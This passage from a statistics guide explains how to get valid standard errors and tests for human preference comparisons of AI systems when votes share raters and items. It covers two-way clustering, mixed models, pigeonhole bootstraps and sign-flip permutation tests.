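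Regressions add another small-sample problem. *Cluster-Robust Inference in Small Samples Using Bias Corrections* (2026) shows that, with one-way clustering, the bias of the variance estimate relative to the true variance is on the order of one over the number of clusters. It also finds that the standard estimates remain too small when the explanatory variable has only two values. A regression testing whether experts and other people prefer different systems would have such a variable.

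The two-way estimate falls further below the true standard error when raters cast unequal numbers of votes. In the earlier example with 1,000 items, one of 20 raters cast half of the votes, which raised the true standard error from 0.059 to 0.119. The two-way estimate would be only about 0.071. Because the overall mean lies halfway between this rater's average and everyone else's, the rater's residuals reflect only half of the distance between the two averages. Squaring them reduces the rater's contribution to the estimated variance to about a quarter of what it should be. With a standard error of 0.071, a 5% test would find a difference between equal systems about a quarter of the time, even though the analyst had clustered correctly.

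The formula can also produce a negative variance, because it subtracts. Cameron and colleagues report that this is infrequent and happens mainly when there are very few clusters and no real need to cluster in both directions. They suggest using the larger of the two one-way standard errors instead. Another remedy is to leave out the subtraction, which guarantees a positive estimate but makes it too large. *Two-way Clustering Robust Variance Estimator in Quantile Regression Models* (2026) finds slightly fewer rejections with this version in its simulations. In the example, it would raise the standard error only modestly, from 0.084 to 0.089, but if there were no rater or item effects, it would make the standard error about 41% too large. Davezies and colleagues propose a variance estimate that is always positive, and their simulations suggest it may do much better than the original formula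 with few clusters.

### Interactions without rater or item effects

A less obvious failure occurs when raters and items have no average effects but interact. Suppose half of the prompts ask for code and half for prose. Half of the raters prefer B on code and A on prose, and the other half have the opposite preferences. Each rater's average preference over all prompts is zero, and so is each prompt's average over all raters, so the rater and prompt variance components are both zero. But a sample may contain slightly too many code prompts and slightly too many raters who prefer B on code, and the mean score depends on the product of these two imbalances. The product of two normal variables isn't normal, because it is more often very close to zero, and more often far from it, than a normal variable with the same variance.

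Hounyo and Lin (2026), in *Bootstrap Inference under General Two-way Clustering*, distinguish five cases for large samples, and the estimate is normal in three of them. Its distribution depends on the item component times the number of votes per item, and on the rater component times the number of votes per rater. If either product is large, the estimate is approximately normal. If both are close to zero and a patterned interaction remains, the estimate is not normal. In an intermediate case, no method can reliably estimate the distribution without further assumptions, and one can't always tell from the data that this case applies.

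Hounyo, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Uniform Inference for Two-Way Clustered Data*, avoid the problem by changing the estimate instead of the standard error. For the example, their method would assign each of the 20 raters a different item at random and average just those 20 votes. No two of them share a rater or an item, so they are independent and the ordinary standard error is correct. The analyst repeats this B times and averages the results. The variance is then

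V_B = (1 − 1/B) Var(Ȳ) + σ²/(JB),

where J is the number of raters (or the number of items, if that is smaller) and σ² is the variance of a single vote. As long as B grows more slowly than J, the normal approximation holds whatever the strength of the rater and item effects, under mild conditions on extreme values. This is what "uniform" means in the title.

Hounyo and colleagues ran simulations with equal numbers of rows and columns, between 25 and 100, and 10,000 repetitions. When the data consisted of row effects and column effects, intervals from two-way clustering contained the true mean close to the intended 95% of the time. When the data consisted only of products of a row value and a column value, they contained it 60% to 62% of the time. Nearly all of this shortfall comes from negative variance estimates, which occur about 39% of the time in large samples of this kind and for which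 Hounyo and colleagues set the interval's length to zero. Their own intervals, with B set to the cube root of the number of rows, contained the true mean at least 95% of the time in this design.

For preference data, the method would make the standard error much larger. In the example, the cube-root rule gives B = 2 and a standard error of 0.169, twice the usual 0.085. A less cautious rule in the same paper gives B = 6 and a standard error of 0.120. The method is also little needed here, because rater and item effects account for 90% of the variance of the mean. Single votes also contain a good deal of pure chance, unlike the simulated products, and this pushes the mean towards a normal distribution. The method makes more sense for a collection in which rater and item averages hardly vary but preferences clearly depend on who judges what.

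### Mixed-effects models

For preference scores, the mixed-effects model is the additive model, Y_ij = μ + a_i + b_j + e_ij, with the further assumption that the item effects a_i, rater effects b_j and remainders e_ij are independent and normal. Software estimates the variance components by restricted maximum likelihood and uses them to calculate the standard error of μ. In the fully crossed example, this standard error would be about 0.085.

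A mixed model has the greatest advantage over clustering when votes are unevenly distributed. If one of 20 raters casts half of the votes on 1,000 items, a plain average gives that rater half of the weight. A mixed model with the right variance components gives the rater 8% of the weight, because the last few hundred votes from the same person add little information, and the standard error falls from 0.119 to 0.065. The estimate then describes the average rater instead of the average vote. If very active raters have different tastes from everyone else, these two averages differ, and the analyst has to choose between them.

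A mixed model accounts only for the kinds of dependence its formula includes, whereas two-way clustering allows any pattern of correlation among votes that share a rater or an item. An analyst who thinks that raters' tastes vary by topic may have to add an effect to the mixed model for each combination of rater and topic.

Because a vote has only two values, many analysts would use a logistic version, in which μ + a_i + b_j is the log-odds that B wins. This changes the meaning of μ, which now describes a typical rater judging a typical item. The overall win rate is closer to 50% than the win rate for that pair. If μ is 1 and the combined rater and item effects have a standard deviation of 2, B wins 73% of votes for the typical rater and item but about 66% overall.

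### Separate ratings need slopes

Some studies ask people to rate each system's response separately, for example from 1 to 7. The model then needs more terms. Write X = −½ for system A and +½ for system B. The rating that rater j gives system s on item i is

R_ijs = β₀ + A_i + B_j + (β₁ + a_i + b_j) X_s + ε_ijs.

The *random intercepts* A_i and B_j describe how high the ratings are on an item, or from a rater, for both systems together. The *random slopes* a_i and b_j describe how far B's advantage on that item, or with that rater, departs from its average β₁. Subtracting A's rating from B's gives

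R_ijB − R_ijA = β₁ + a_i + b_j + (ε_ijB − ε_ijA).

The intercepts have cancelled, and the slopes now play the part of the item and rater effects in the preference model. The variance of the estimated advantage in a fully crossed design is therefore

σ_a²/I + σ_b²/J + 2σ_ε²/(IJ).

A model with only random intercepts accounts for severe raters and hard prompts, which don't affect the comparison, but leaves out variation in the estimated difference across raters and items, which does. Its standard error will be almost as wrong as the naive one, even though the software output lists raters and items as random effects.

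### The dispute over slopes

Psychologists and linguists disagree about when to include random slopes. Barr, Levy and colleagues (2013), in *Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing*, argued for the *maximal* model, which includes every random effect the design justifies. According to a later article, *Specifying the Random Effect Structure in Linear Mixed Effect Models*, their simulations varied the number of items, whether each item appeared under both treatments, and whether there was a real effect. In these simulations, maximal models had good false-positive rates and good power (the chance of detecting a real effect).

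*Parsimonious Mixed Models* (2015), by Douglas Bates and colleagues, objects that maximal models are often too complex for the data. The software then fails to find a solution, or finds one with meaningless estimates, and a better algorithm won't help. Matuschek, Kliegl and colleagues (2015), in *Balancing Type I Error and Power in Linear Mixed Models*, a group that includes Bates, measured what the extra terms cost. They simulated an experiment in which 50 people responded to 20 items under two conditions, with a true difference of either 0 or 25 milliseconds. In the case least favourable to the maximal model, the data contained no random slopes at all:

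| Model | False-positive rate | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Maximal, with correlations between intercepts and slopes | 3.0% | 36% |
| Both slopes, no correlations | 3.3% | 38% |
| Slope for people only | 4.2% | 43% |
| Slope for items only | 4.0% | 40% |
| Intercepts only | 5.1% | 46% |

The maximal model was overly conservative, so it missed some real effects. Matuschek and colleagues then added slopes of increasing size and selected a model by removing terms from the maximal one until the fit became significantly worse. They tested at the 20% level instead of 5% to avoid removing terms too readily. With small slopes, the selected model had more power than the maximal one. Its false-positive rate was somewhat above 5%, but not much above the maximal model's highest rate. With large slopes, the procedure nearly always kept the maximal model.

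Leaving out slopes that exist does far more harm than including unnecessary ones. For the same experiment, the variance formula implies that a model with only intercepts would have a false-positive rate of about 12% if slopes for people and items had a standard deviation of 40 milliseconds. The rate would be about 43% at 120 milliseconds, the largest value in the simulations. Including unnecessary slopes lowered power from 46% to 36%, but a developer can make up that loss with more prompts and raters.

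Prompts are also likely to produce large slopes. At 120 milliseconds, the variance of the slopes is 0.08 times the remaining variance of a difference between two responses. In the invented preference data, the ratio is 0.27 for items and 0.07 for raters. If real prompts differ by a similar amount, both sides of the dispute would keep the item slope. The rater slope is more likely to be removed by mistake. The pilot calculation showed that five raters can easily produce an estimate of zero for a rater component of 0.05, and a procedure that removes unsupported terms would then remove it.

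Researchers still follow both practices. *Apparent Talker Variability and Speaking Style Similarity Can Enhance Comprehension*, a study of how listeners adapt to accents, says that the choice of slopes is a major area of disagreement but that including all random intercepts is uncontroversial. *Shared Principles of Individuation Underpin Object–Event Correspondences Cross‐Linguistically* starts from the maximal model and removes terms until the fit converges. *Asymmetrical cross–linguistic semantic activation in Portuguese–English–Chinese trilinguals* omits all slopes because maximal models gave unstable estimates with only 24 items in each direction of translation. This instability is a practical difficulty and doesn't show that the items behave alike. With so few items, any difference between them also has a large influence on the average.

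Preference data avoid most of the dispute. When the analyst subtracts one system's rating from the other's, the contested slopes become random intercepts, which almost everyone would include. The subtraction also removes the correlations between intercepts and slopes, which cause many of the convergence problems. The raters and prompts are the same in both versions of the data, so it would be odd to include an effect in one and omit it in the other.

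### Choosing an approach

If items are nested in raters, clustering by rater is enough, because any two votes that share an item also share a rater. For nested groups in general, Cameron and colleagues recommend clustering at the highest level.

Two-way clustering is the simplest sound choice when raters and items are crossed, raters cast similar numbers of votes, and items receive similar numbers of votes. As a rule of thumb, it needs at least about 20 raters and 20 items. It also needs a t cutoff based on whichever count is smaller. Two-way clustering also works for logistic models, including the Bradley-Terry models used to rank several systems.

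A mixed-effects model is better if vote counts are very uneven, or if the analyst also wants variance components to plan the next data collection. The model should include a rater effect and an item effect on B's advantage, and should keep both even if their estimates are not significant. The two-way clustered standard error is also worth computing, because if it is much larger than the model's and the votes are fairly even, the model has probably missed some dependence.

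With fewer than about ten raters, neither approach is reliable for claims about people in general. An analyst can try resampling or permutation methods, but these don't make up for having too few raters. Otherwise, the analyst should limit the claim to the people who voted and report a standard error that covers only the sampling of items.

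## Bootstrapping raters and items

Clustering and mixed-effects models work well for a mean, but a developer may want a standard error for a more complicated statistic, such as the ratio of B's win rate on code to its win rate on prose. The *bootstrap* treats the sample as the population and draws new samples from it *with replacement*, so some votes appear several times and others not at all. The analyst recalculates the statistic on each new sample and uses the standard deviation of the results as the standard error.

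### Drawing single votes

Suppose the analyst draws 1,000 single votes with replacement from the 1,000 in the example with 20 raters and 50 items. A rater who leans towards B cast 50 of the original votes and will supply 50 of the new ones, give or take seven. Every new sample therefore contains nearly the same lean, and the bootstrap misses most of the variation that would come from recruiting 20 different raters. The same is true of the items. The bootstrap standard error is 0.032, the same as the naive value.

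Owen (2007), in *The Pigeonhole Bootstrap*, calculated that this method understates the variance contributed by raters by a factor of roughly the number of votes per rater, and the variance contributed by items by a factor of roughly the number of votes per item. In the example, these factors are 50 and 20. In 100 million film ratings released by Netflix, where some films had over 200,000 ratings, they were about 646 for customers and 56,200 for films.

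Recent AI papers often resample whole groups of rows, because resampling correlated rows individually would understate the variance. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), a study of language models, resamples clusters for this reason. *DeepFact* (2026), which tests the checking of claims in research reports, resamples whole reports 20,000 times and calls an improvement significant if the 95% interval excludes zero. Both methods resample only one factor. If the same annotators label several reports, resampling only the reports does not account for differences between annotators.

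Humphrey and Swingley (2018), in *Regression Analysis of Proportion Outcomes with Random Effects*, redraw only the factor with more members because they found that bootstrapping several factors at once was too conservative. They cite a result by Bakshy and Eckles that redrawing one factor gives valid tests under the typical null hypothesis. This defence is plausible if the null hypothesis is that a treatment changes nothing for any person on any item. But two systems can be equally good on average while one is better at code and the other at prose, and the item effects in preference scores measure such differences. In the example, the true standard error is 0.085, but redrawing only items gives 0.068 and redrawing only raters gives 0.056.

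### The pigeonhole bootstrap

The *pigeonhole bootstrap* draws both factors. Picture the votes in a table with one row per item and one column per rater. For the example, the procedure is:

1. Draw 20 raters from the 20 raters, with replacement.
2. Independently, draw 50 items from the 50 items, with replacement.
3. Keep each vote as often as its rater's count times its item's count. If the draw includes a rater twice and an item three times, that rater's vote on that item counts six times. If either count is zero, the vote drops out.
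4. Calculate the statistic from the votes that remain, and repeat all the steps several thousand times.

On average, about 41% of the original votes appear at least once in a new sample. A rater's votes now enter or leave together, and so do an item's, so the results vary with the choice of raters and items.

The resulting variance is slightly too large. For a full table with many rows and columns, Owen (2011), in *Bootstrapping r-Fold Tensor Data*, gives its average value as

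V_pigeonhole ≈ σ_a²/I + σ_b²/J + 3σ_e²/(IJ),

which differs from the true variance formula only by the 3. The remainder enters three times because of how the draws work. Drawing items picks up the variance between item averages, and each of those averages contains the mean of 20 remainders as well as the item effect. Drawing raters picks up the remainder again in the rater averages. The third contribution comes from the part of each vote that neither its item average nor its rater average explains.

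In the example, the formula gives 0.0040 + 0.0025 + 0.00225 = 0.00875, so the standard error is 0.094, compared with the true 0.085. An exact calculation for a table as small as 20 by 50 gives 0.092. Under the assumptions used earlier for clustered standard errors, a 5% test with a standard error of 0.092 would have a false-positive rate of about 3.4%. It would miss a few more real differences than it should, but its error is much smaller than that of the naive test, which has a 47% false-positive rate.

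How conservative the method is depends on the design. The following standard errors come from Owen's general formula, applied to the four ways of buying 1,000 votes described earlier:

| Raters | Items | True value | Drawing single votes | Pigeonhole bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50 | 0.085 | 0.032 | 0.092 |
| 20 | 1,000 | 0.059 | 0.032 | 0.072 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 0.069 | 0.032 | 0.082 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.032 | 0.032 | 0.055 |

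The pigeonhole bootstrap is least accurate when no two votes share a rater or an item, where it overstates the variance by a factor of three. Simpler methods work for all of the last three designs. With 20 raters and 1,000 items, only one rater judges each item, so the analyst can resample raters and keep all of their votes, which gives 0.057. With 1,000 raters and 50 items, the analyst can resample items in the same way. When every vote has its own rater and item, resampling individual votes is correct.

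Owen's result requires that no rater or item account for a large share of the votes, but raters can differ in variability and the table can have empty cells. In the earlier case where one of 20 raters cast half of the votes on 1,000 items, his formula gives 0.082, well below the true 0.119. The bootstrap shares this weakness with two-way clustering for the same reason.

The bootstrap also doesn't make up for having few raters. When there are so many items that only the rater term matters, the interval from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the resampled means will wrongly exclude zero about 7% of the time with 20 raters and about 15% of the time with five. A safer interval uses the standard deviation of the resampled means and the t cutoff for the number of raters or the number of items, whichever is smaller.

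### Unequal sample sizes and the Netflix example

Every new sample has 1,000 votes if the table is full, but if the table has gaps, the number varies between samples, which can shift their average result away from the original one. Owen encountered this when he asked whether Netflix customers gave higher ratings on Sundays (3.616 stars on average) than on Tuesdays (3.596). In ten pigeonhole samples, the daily averages had biases that were noticeable relative to their small standard errors. These biases almost cancelled in the difference between the two days. That difference was about eight times its standard error, so Owen concluded that it was real.

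A developer with a partly crossed collection should therefore compare the average of the bootstrap results with the original estimate. If the gap is large relative to the standard error, the vote counts are probably too uneven for the method. Differences, such as B's mean score among experts minus its mean score among other raters, are often less affected than the two scores.

Owen studied only the average of the variance estimate. Davezies and colleagues later proved that the distribution of the bootstrap results approaches the correct distribution as the numbers of raters and items grow. Their proof covers means and many smooth functions of the data, such as the ratio of win rates from the start of this section.

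### Why no exact bootstrap exists

Owen's method is an approximation because an exact one is impossible, as McCullagh (2000) proved in *Resampling and exchangeable arrays*. For a full table, the unbiased estimate of the variance of the mean is

s_item²/I + s_rater²/J − s_e²/(IJ),

where s_item² and s_rater² are the variances of the item and rater averages, and s_e² is the estimated remainder component. Both sets of averages contain the remainder, so the formula has to subtract it once. The result can then be negative. Take two raters and two items, and suppose the first rater prefers B on the first item and A on the second, while the other rater has the opposite preferences. Every item average and every rater average is zero, s_e² is 4, and the formula gives −1.

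No bootstrap can reproduce that negative value, because a bootstrap variance is an average of squares. The pigeonhole bootstrap gives +0.25 for the same four votes. McCullagh showed that the formula above is the only quadratic function of the votes that has the right average and treats all raters alike and all items alike. If a bootstrap fills new tables with votes from the original one, by a rule that doesn't depend on how the votes turned out, its variance is also a quadratic function of the votes, so it can't have the right average for every combination of variance components.

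The failure matters mainly when raters and items have almost no average effects. McCullagh found that otherwise the pigeonhole variance is close to the true variance in large tables. An analyst who needs only a standard error for the mean of a full table can use the unbiased formula instead of the bootstrap, setting any negative rater or item component to zero.

In large tables, the pigeonhole bootstrap amounts to two-way clustering with the naive variance added instead of subtracted. Owen notes that one could also run the naive bootstrap and subtract twice its variance from the pigeonhole variance, though the result might again be negative. In the example, the subtraction would lower the standard error from 0.092 to 0.080, which is too small. Owen suggests that accepting a slightly wide interval may be better, and this seems right for a comparison of two systems.

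Another approach is to estimate the rater effects, item effects and remainders, draw from each set separately, and add the draws together. *Bootstrap with Clustering in Two or More Dimensions* (Menzel, 2017) shows that the simplest version also triples the variance when raters and items have no effects, because every estimated effect includes an average of remainders. Menzel's own method combines redrawing with the *wild bootstrap*, which multiplies residuals by random numbers. It adapts to whether effects are present, and McCullagh's proof does not apply to it because it does more than copy original votes. But Menzel proves that no method can estimate the distribution of the mean equally reliably in all cases, including those where raters and items interact without having average effects. For these, he offers a valid but conservative combined procedure.

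### Random weights for large, sparse collections

Drawing exactly as many raters as there are in the data is awkward when the votes are spread over many computers, because the computers must all use the same count for each rater. Owen and Eckles (2012), in *Bootstrapping Data Arrays of Arbitrary Order*, avoid this coordination by replacing the counts with independent random weights. Each rater and each item gets a weight with mean 1 and variance 1, and each vote's weight is the product of its rater's and item's weights. The analyst calculates the weighted statistic, then repeats this with new weights. The variance is nearly the same as with counts.

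Owen and Eckles compared several distributions for the weights. "Double-or-nothing" weights, which are 0 or 2 with equal probability, give the most stable variance estimate for a given number of repetitions, although the differences are small. But each repetition uses only about a quarter of the votes, because a vote counts only if both of its weights are 2. When preference data are sparse, a system with few votes could lose all of them. Exponential weights are always positive and keep every vote, so they are a better choice when some systems or topics appear rarely.

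The method also works with more than two factors. Owen and Eckles used it to compare the length of Facebook comments by British and American users, allowing for variation among commenters, the people who shared the links, and the links. British users wrote slightly longer comments on mobile devices and slightly shorter ones on the standard website, and both differences were statistically significant. Adding a third factor makes the remainder count about seven times instead of three, so an analyst should add one only if it matters. If each prompt belongs to a single conversation, the analyst can weight the conversations instead of the prompts and stay with two factors.

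With two factors, the estimated variance is at most about three times too large. Owen and Eckles consider this far more acceptable than the error from resampling individual ratings, which can make the estimate up to 56,200 times too small.

### Three ways to redraw raters

How much difference does the choice of bootstrap make in human evaluations of AI systems? Pandita and colleagues, in their 2026 study of multi-level resampling, compared three schemes:

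- *Items and raters drawn separately.* Every rater drawn judges every item drawn, as in the pigeonhole bootstrap.
- *Raters redrawn within each item.* The scheme draws items, then draws raters afresh for each one from the people who judged it. It doesn't follow a rater from one item to the next.
- *Batches.* The scheme draws batches of items, then items within each batch, then raters from the people who judged that batch.

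They used three datasets. DICES contains 350 chatbot conversations, and all 123 raters judged the safety of every one. The Stanford toxicity dataset has 107,620 social media comments and 17,280 raters, and the same raters judged all 20 comments in a batch. In D3code, 4,309 people in 21 countries rated 4,554 items for offensiveness.

None of these datasets compares two AI systems, so Pandita and colleagues simulated human "gold" ratings, a system A and a worse system B, as in the earlier budget studies, but this time drew all the ratings from the real data. They drew the gold ratings with one of the schemes. For each system, they kept the same items but drew new raters, and they then changed a fixed share of B's ratings at random. They measured how much closer A came to the gold ratings than B did. To see what differences would arise by chance, they shuffled the ratings between A and B and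 measured again. The p-value is the proportion of results from the shuffled data that exceed those from the unshuffled data, over 1,000 repetitions.

Pandita and colleagues tried total budgets of 100 to 50,000 ratings, with 1 to 100 ratings per item. The table shows results with 30% of B's ratings changed, giving the smallest budget at which the p-value fell below 0.05 and, in brackets, that p-value. Accuracy, precision, recall and F1 use only the most common rating of each item. Mean absolute error here is the average absolute difference between the distribution of a system's ratings on an item and that of the gold ratings, and "wins" counts the items on which each system has the smaller error. The last two measures also compare whole distributions.

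| Measure | DICES: items and raters separately | DICES: raters within items | D3code: raters within items | Toxicity: raters within items | Toxicity: batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 5,000 (0.045) | 5,000 (0.019) | 10,000 (0.018) | 500 (0.035) | 2,500 (0.009) |
| Mean absolute error | 1,000 (0.032) | 1,000 (0.020) | 1,000 (0.034) | 500 (0.011) | 1,000 (0.034) |
| Wins | 1,000 (0.035) | 1,000 (0.026) | 1,000 (0.044) | 500 (0.024) | 2,500 (0.006) |
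| Precision | not reached | 50,000 (0.036) | 25,000 (0.014) | 1,000 (0.022) | 2,500 (0.030) |
| Recall | 2,500 (0.050) | 2,500 (0.039) | 5,000 (0.025) | 500 (0.028) | 2,500 (0.007) |
| F1 | 2,500 (0.029) | 2,500 (0.018) | 2,500 (0.019) | 500 (0.018) | 1,000 (0.039) |
| Kullback-Leibler divergence | 2,500 (0.042) | 2,500 (0.031) | 2,500 (0.021) | 500 (0.035) | 2,500 (0.008) |
| Jensen-Shannon distance | 1,000 (0.037) | 1,000 (0.026) | 1,000 (0.033) | 500 (0.008) | 1,000 (0.030) |

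On DICES, redrawing raters within items gives every measure a lower p-value than drawing items and raters separately. For accuracy at 5,000 ratings, p is 0.019 instead of 0.045. When the systems differ less, with only 20% of B's ratings changed, accuracy reaches significance at 25,000 ratings with the first method but never with the second.

Accounting for the batches made a larger difference on the toxicity data. For accuracy, the required budget rose from 500 to 2,500 ratings, with one rating per comment in both cases. Without batches, 500 ratings can come from as many as 500 people, but with batches of 20 comments they come from at most 25, and each person's severity affects 20 comments. Pandita and colleagues tried no budgets between 250 and 500 or between 1,000 and 2,500, so the true increase could be anywhere from twofold to tenfold.

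Pandita and colleagues conclude that ignoring raters' behaviour across items leads to substantial underestimates of p-values, and they recommend more raters per item. Their evidence doesn't fully support this recommendation. When the scheme draws items and raters separately, the number of ratings per item is also the total number of raters. For mean absolute error on DICES, the best number of ratings per item rose from 40 to 100 when they switched to this scheme, but the simulation doesn't separate the effect of more ratings on each item from the effect of more people overall. A developer can also involve more people by giving each of them fewer items.

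Each entry in the table is also the lowest p-value found across up to about 15 choices of the number of ratings per item. A developer who must choose one number in advance may do worse, and small differences between entries may be due to chance. Large budgets reuse the data more heavily, since 50,000 ratings are more than DICES contains. Pandita and colleagues acknowledge that drawing repeatedly from a limited pool of raters is a poor substitute for recruiting more.

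A more basic limitation is that B is worse than A in every reported comparison, so a lower p-value could mean either that a scheme detects real differences better or that it exaggerates the evidence. To tell which, one would have to simulate two equally good systems many times and count how often each scheme gives a p-value below 0.05. The study doesn't report these false-positive rates, but for the mean preference score they can be calculated from the additive model. In the example with 20 raters and 50 items, redrawing raters within items gives a standard error of 0.074 instead of 0.085, so a 5% test would declare a difference between equal systems about 9% of the time.

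## Choosing what to swap in a permutation test

The bootstrap estimates how much the mean would vary with other raters and items. A *permutation test* instead compares the observed mean with the means that result from relabelling the data in ways that shouldn't matter if the null hypothesis is true. For preference votes, the relabelling is a *sign flip*, in which the analyst swaps A and B so that a vote of +1 becomes −1. The difficult part is deciding which votes to flip together.

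### The test on ten votes

Suppose ten raters each vote once, on ten different prompts, and B wins nine of the votes. The mean preference score is 0.8. The test has four steps:

1. List every way of flipping some of the votes and leaving the rest alone. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 patterns, including the one that flips nothing.
2. Calculate the mean for each pattern.
3. Count the patterns with a mean at least as far from zero as 0.8. There are 22, half of them with nine or ten wins for B and half with nine or ten wins for A.
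4. Divide by the number of patterns. The p-value is 22/1,024, or 0.021.

If every rater was equally likely to choose either system, all 1,024 patterns were equally likely, and only 22 of them are this lopsided. The test is *exact*, meaning its false-positive rate can't exceed the stated level even with few votes, and it needs no normal approximation.

With 1,000 votes, there are too many patterns to list, so software usually draws m of them at random. The p-value is then (1 + k)/(m + 1), where k is the number of draws with a mean at least as extreme as the observed one, and the added 1 counts the original votes. *Exact Paired-Permutation Testing for Structured Test Statistics* (Zmigrod, Vieira and Cotterell, 2022) gives an algorithm that computes the distribution exactly, without listing the patterns, for statistics that depend on a sum of whole numbers, as the mean preference score does.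 With 10,000 sentences, it took about 0.1 seconds, while 20,000 random draws took about 1 second. The exact p-value has no random sampling error, but it can still be wrong if the test flips the wrong votes.

To see how that error arises, suppose the same ten votes came from five raters with two votes each. Four raters chose B both times, and the fifth chose each system once. If a rater's two votes tend to agree, it makes more sense to flip them together. The fifth rater's votes then always cancel, so the mean is as extreme as 0.8 only when the other four raters all favor the same system. This happens in 2 of the 16 possible flip patterns for those four raters, so p is 0.125, compared with 0.021 when each vote is flipped separately.

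If the null hypothesis is true, the flips must leave the joint distribution of the votes unchanged, not just the distribution of each vote. For example, if a rater's two votes usually favor the same system, flipping only one of them turns a likely outcome into an unlikely one.

### Two meanings of "no difference"

Whether a flip meets this requirement depends on what the analyst means by "no difference" between A and B. Under the *strict null*, the systems are interchangeable for every rater on every item, so each vote is an independent toss of a fair coin. In the additive model, this means that μ, every item effect a_i, every rater effect b_j and any interaction between them are zero. Under the *average null*, only μ must be zero. B may be better at code and worse at prose, and some raters may prefer it while others prefer A, as long as these differences balance out over the populations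 of raters and items.

A permutation test that flips single votes is exact under the strict null. Zmigrod and colleagues explicitly assume that the entries of the dataset are independent of one another under their null distribution. If the software doesn't randomize which side each system's response appears on, raters' habit of choosing the left one can violate the strict null even when the two systems are identical.

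A developer who asks which system is better usually has the average null in mind. If B is better at code and worse at prose, the strict null is false and rejecting it is correct, but the rejection doesn't show that B is better overall.

Even two copies of the same system don't always satisfy the strict null. Suppose both copies write a fresh response to each prompt, and 20 raters see the same pair of responses. One response will often be better than the other by chance, and most of the 20 raters will prefer it. Their votes are therefore dependent, so flipping each vote separately is wrong. Flipping all 20 together gives an exact test, because it amounts to swapping the names of the two copies on that prompt. This works only because the systems are identical, so no rater can lean towards one of them across prompts.

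### What each kind of flip reproduces

In the example with 20 raters, 50 items and 1,000 votes, the false-positive rates under the average null follow from the variance of the flipped means. The planning calculation gives a variance of 0.00725 for the mean of the real votes, which the flips must reproduce. If the flipped means vary less, the cutoff is too close to zero and the test rejects too often.

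Flipping single votes gives each vote its own random sign, so the flipped votes are uncorrelated even if they share a rater or an item. The variance of their mean is the sum of the squared votes divided by 1,000². Each of the 1,000 squared votes is 1, so the variance is 1/1,000, or 0.001.

When a test flips all of a rater's votes together, the flipped mean is the average of the 20 rater averages, each with its own random sign. Its variance is the mean square of a rater average, divided by 20. A rater average contains the rater effect (variance 0.05), the mean of 50 remainders (0.75/50 = 0.015) and the mean of the 50 item effects (0.20/50 = 0.004). These variances add up to 0.069, so the flipped mean has a variance of 0.069/20 = 0.00345.

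When the test flips all votes on an item together, each item average has a variance of 0.24, which is the sum of the variances of the item effect (0.20), the mean of 20 remainders (0.0375) and the mean of the 20 rater effects (0.0025). Dividing by 50 items gives a variance of 0.0048 for the overall mean.

The next table breaks down each variance by source. A test at the 5% level rejects when the observed mean is farther from zero than 1.96 times the standard deviation of the flipped means. The last column gives the probability of rejection when the real standard deviation is 0.085, assuming both distributions are roughly normal.

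| Votes that flip together | Item term | Rater term | Remainder term | Standard deviation | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (single votes) | 0.0002 | 0.00005 | 0.00075 | 0.032 | 47% |
| All votes of a rater | 0.0002 | 0.0025 | 0.00075 | 0.059 | 18% |
| All votes on an item | 0.0040 | 0.00005 | 0.00075 | 0.069 | 11% |
| Real variation | 0.0040 | 0.0025 | 0.00075 | 0.085 | 5% |

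Flipping by rater reproduces the rater term in full but only a twentieth of the item term. If the 50 prompts happen to favour B, all 20 rater averages are a little too high. This shared error has the same sign for every rater in the real data, but random flips make it positive for about half of them and negative for the rest, so it nearly cancels. Flipping by item misses a shared leaning of the 20 raters for the same reason. The resulting rates are almost the same as those for standard errors clustered by rater or by item alone.

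Recruiting more raters raises the false-positive rate if the analyst flips by rater. With 200 raters judging the same 50 items, the variance of the flipped means falls to 0.000345, but the real variance falls only to 0.0043 because the items haven't changed. The false-positive rate rises from 18% to 58%.

Drawing a random sign for each rater and each item, then multiplying each vote by both, is no better than flipping single votes. Two votes by the same rater on different items have independent item signs, so the signed votes are uncorrelated and the variance is again 0.001. In a fully crossed collection, flips can keep each rater's votes together or each item's votes together, but they can't do both without flipping every vote at once.

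### Votes that share nothing

One way around the problem is to discard votes until no two share a rater or an item. Randomly assigning a different item to each rater leaves 20 votes, which is enough for a test, although Hounyo and colleagues average over many such assignments. If the raters and items are independent random samples, each of these votes is equally likely to favour A or B under the average null, regardless of the other votes. The number of wins for B then follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in 20 fair coin tosses. This *sign test* rejects at the 5% level if either system wins at least 15 votes, which happens 4.1% of the time when the systems are equal on average. The test is exact and makes no assumption about the size of the rater and item effects or about interactions between them.

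The sign test leaves 980 of the 1,000 votes unused, which raises the standard error from 0.085 to √(1/20), or 0.22. If B wins 55% of votes, the sign test detects this about 6% of the time, compared with about 22% for a test that uses all the votes with the right standard error. For the sign test to have an 80% chance of detection, B would have to win about 80% of votes, compared with about 62% for the test on all the votes.

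Another random assignment would give a different p-value, so the analyst has to choose the 20 votes without looking at the results. Trying many assignments and reporting the smallest p-value would invalidate the test. The analyst can instead average the p-values from many assignments and double the result, because an average of valid p-values is valid up to a factor of 2. Barber and Ramdas (2026), in *Monte Carlo testing*, trace this result through several earlier papers and build on it. Averaging and doubling makes the answer depend less on the random assignment but loses more power, since the average has to be below 0.025 for significance at the 0.05 level.

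The sign test is best suited to checking a large claimed difference, or to datasets with hundreds of raters who each cast only a few votes. It uses all the data if each rater casts only one vote and each prompt receives only one.

### Dividing by the two-way clustered error

The analyst can keep all 1,000 votes by changing the statistic. Instead of comparing means, the test compares values of

t = mean / two-way clustered standard error,

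and recalculates both the mean and its standard error after each flip. In the real data, the mean varies with a standard deviation of 0.085, and the clustered error is about 0.084. After single-vote flips, the mean varies by only 0.032, but there is no longer any clustering, so the clustered error also falls to about 0.032. In both cases, t has a standard deviation of about 1, so the flipped values of t give a reasonable cutoff for the real one.

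MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2021) proved the theory behind this in *Wild Bootstrap and Asymptotic Inference With Multiway Clustering*. As the numbers of raters and items both grow, t approaches a standard normal distribution if there are rater or item effects, as in the real votes, and also if all the votes are independent, as in the singly flipped votes. Like the proof by Davezies and colleagues, theirs assumes that the raters are exchangeable and so are the items. They note that the additive model satisfies this assumption. It does so for any value of μ, so the assumption doesn't imply that A and B are interchangeable.

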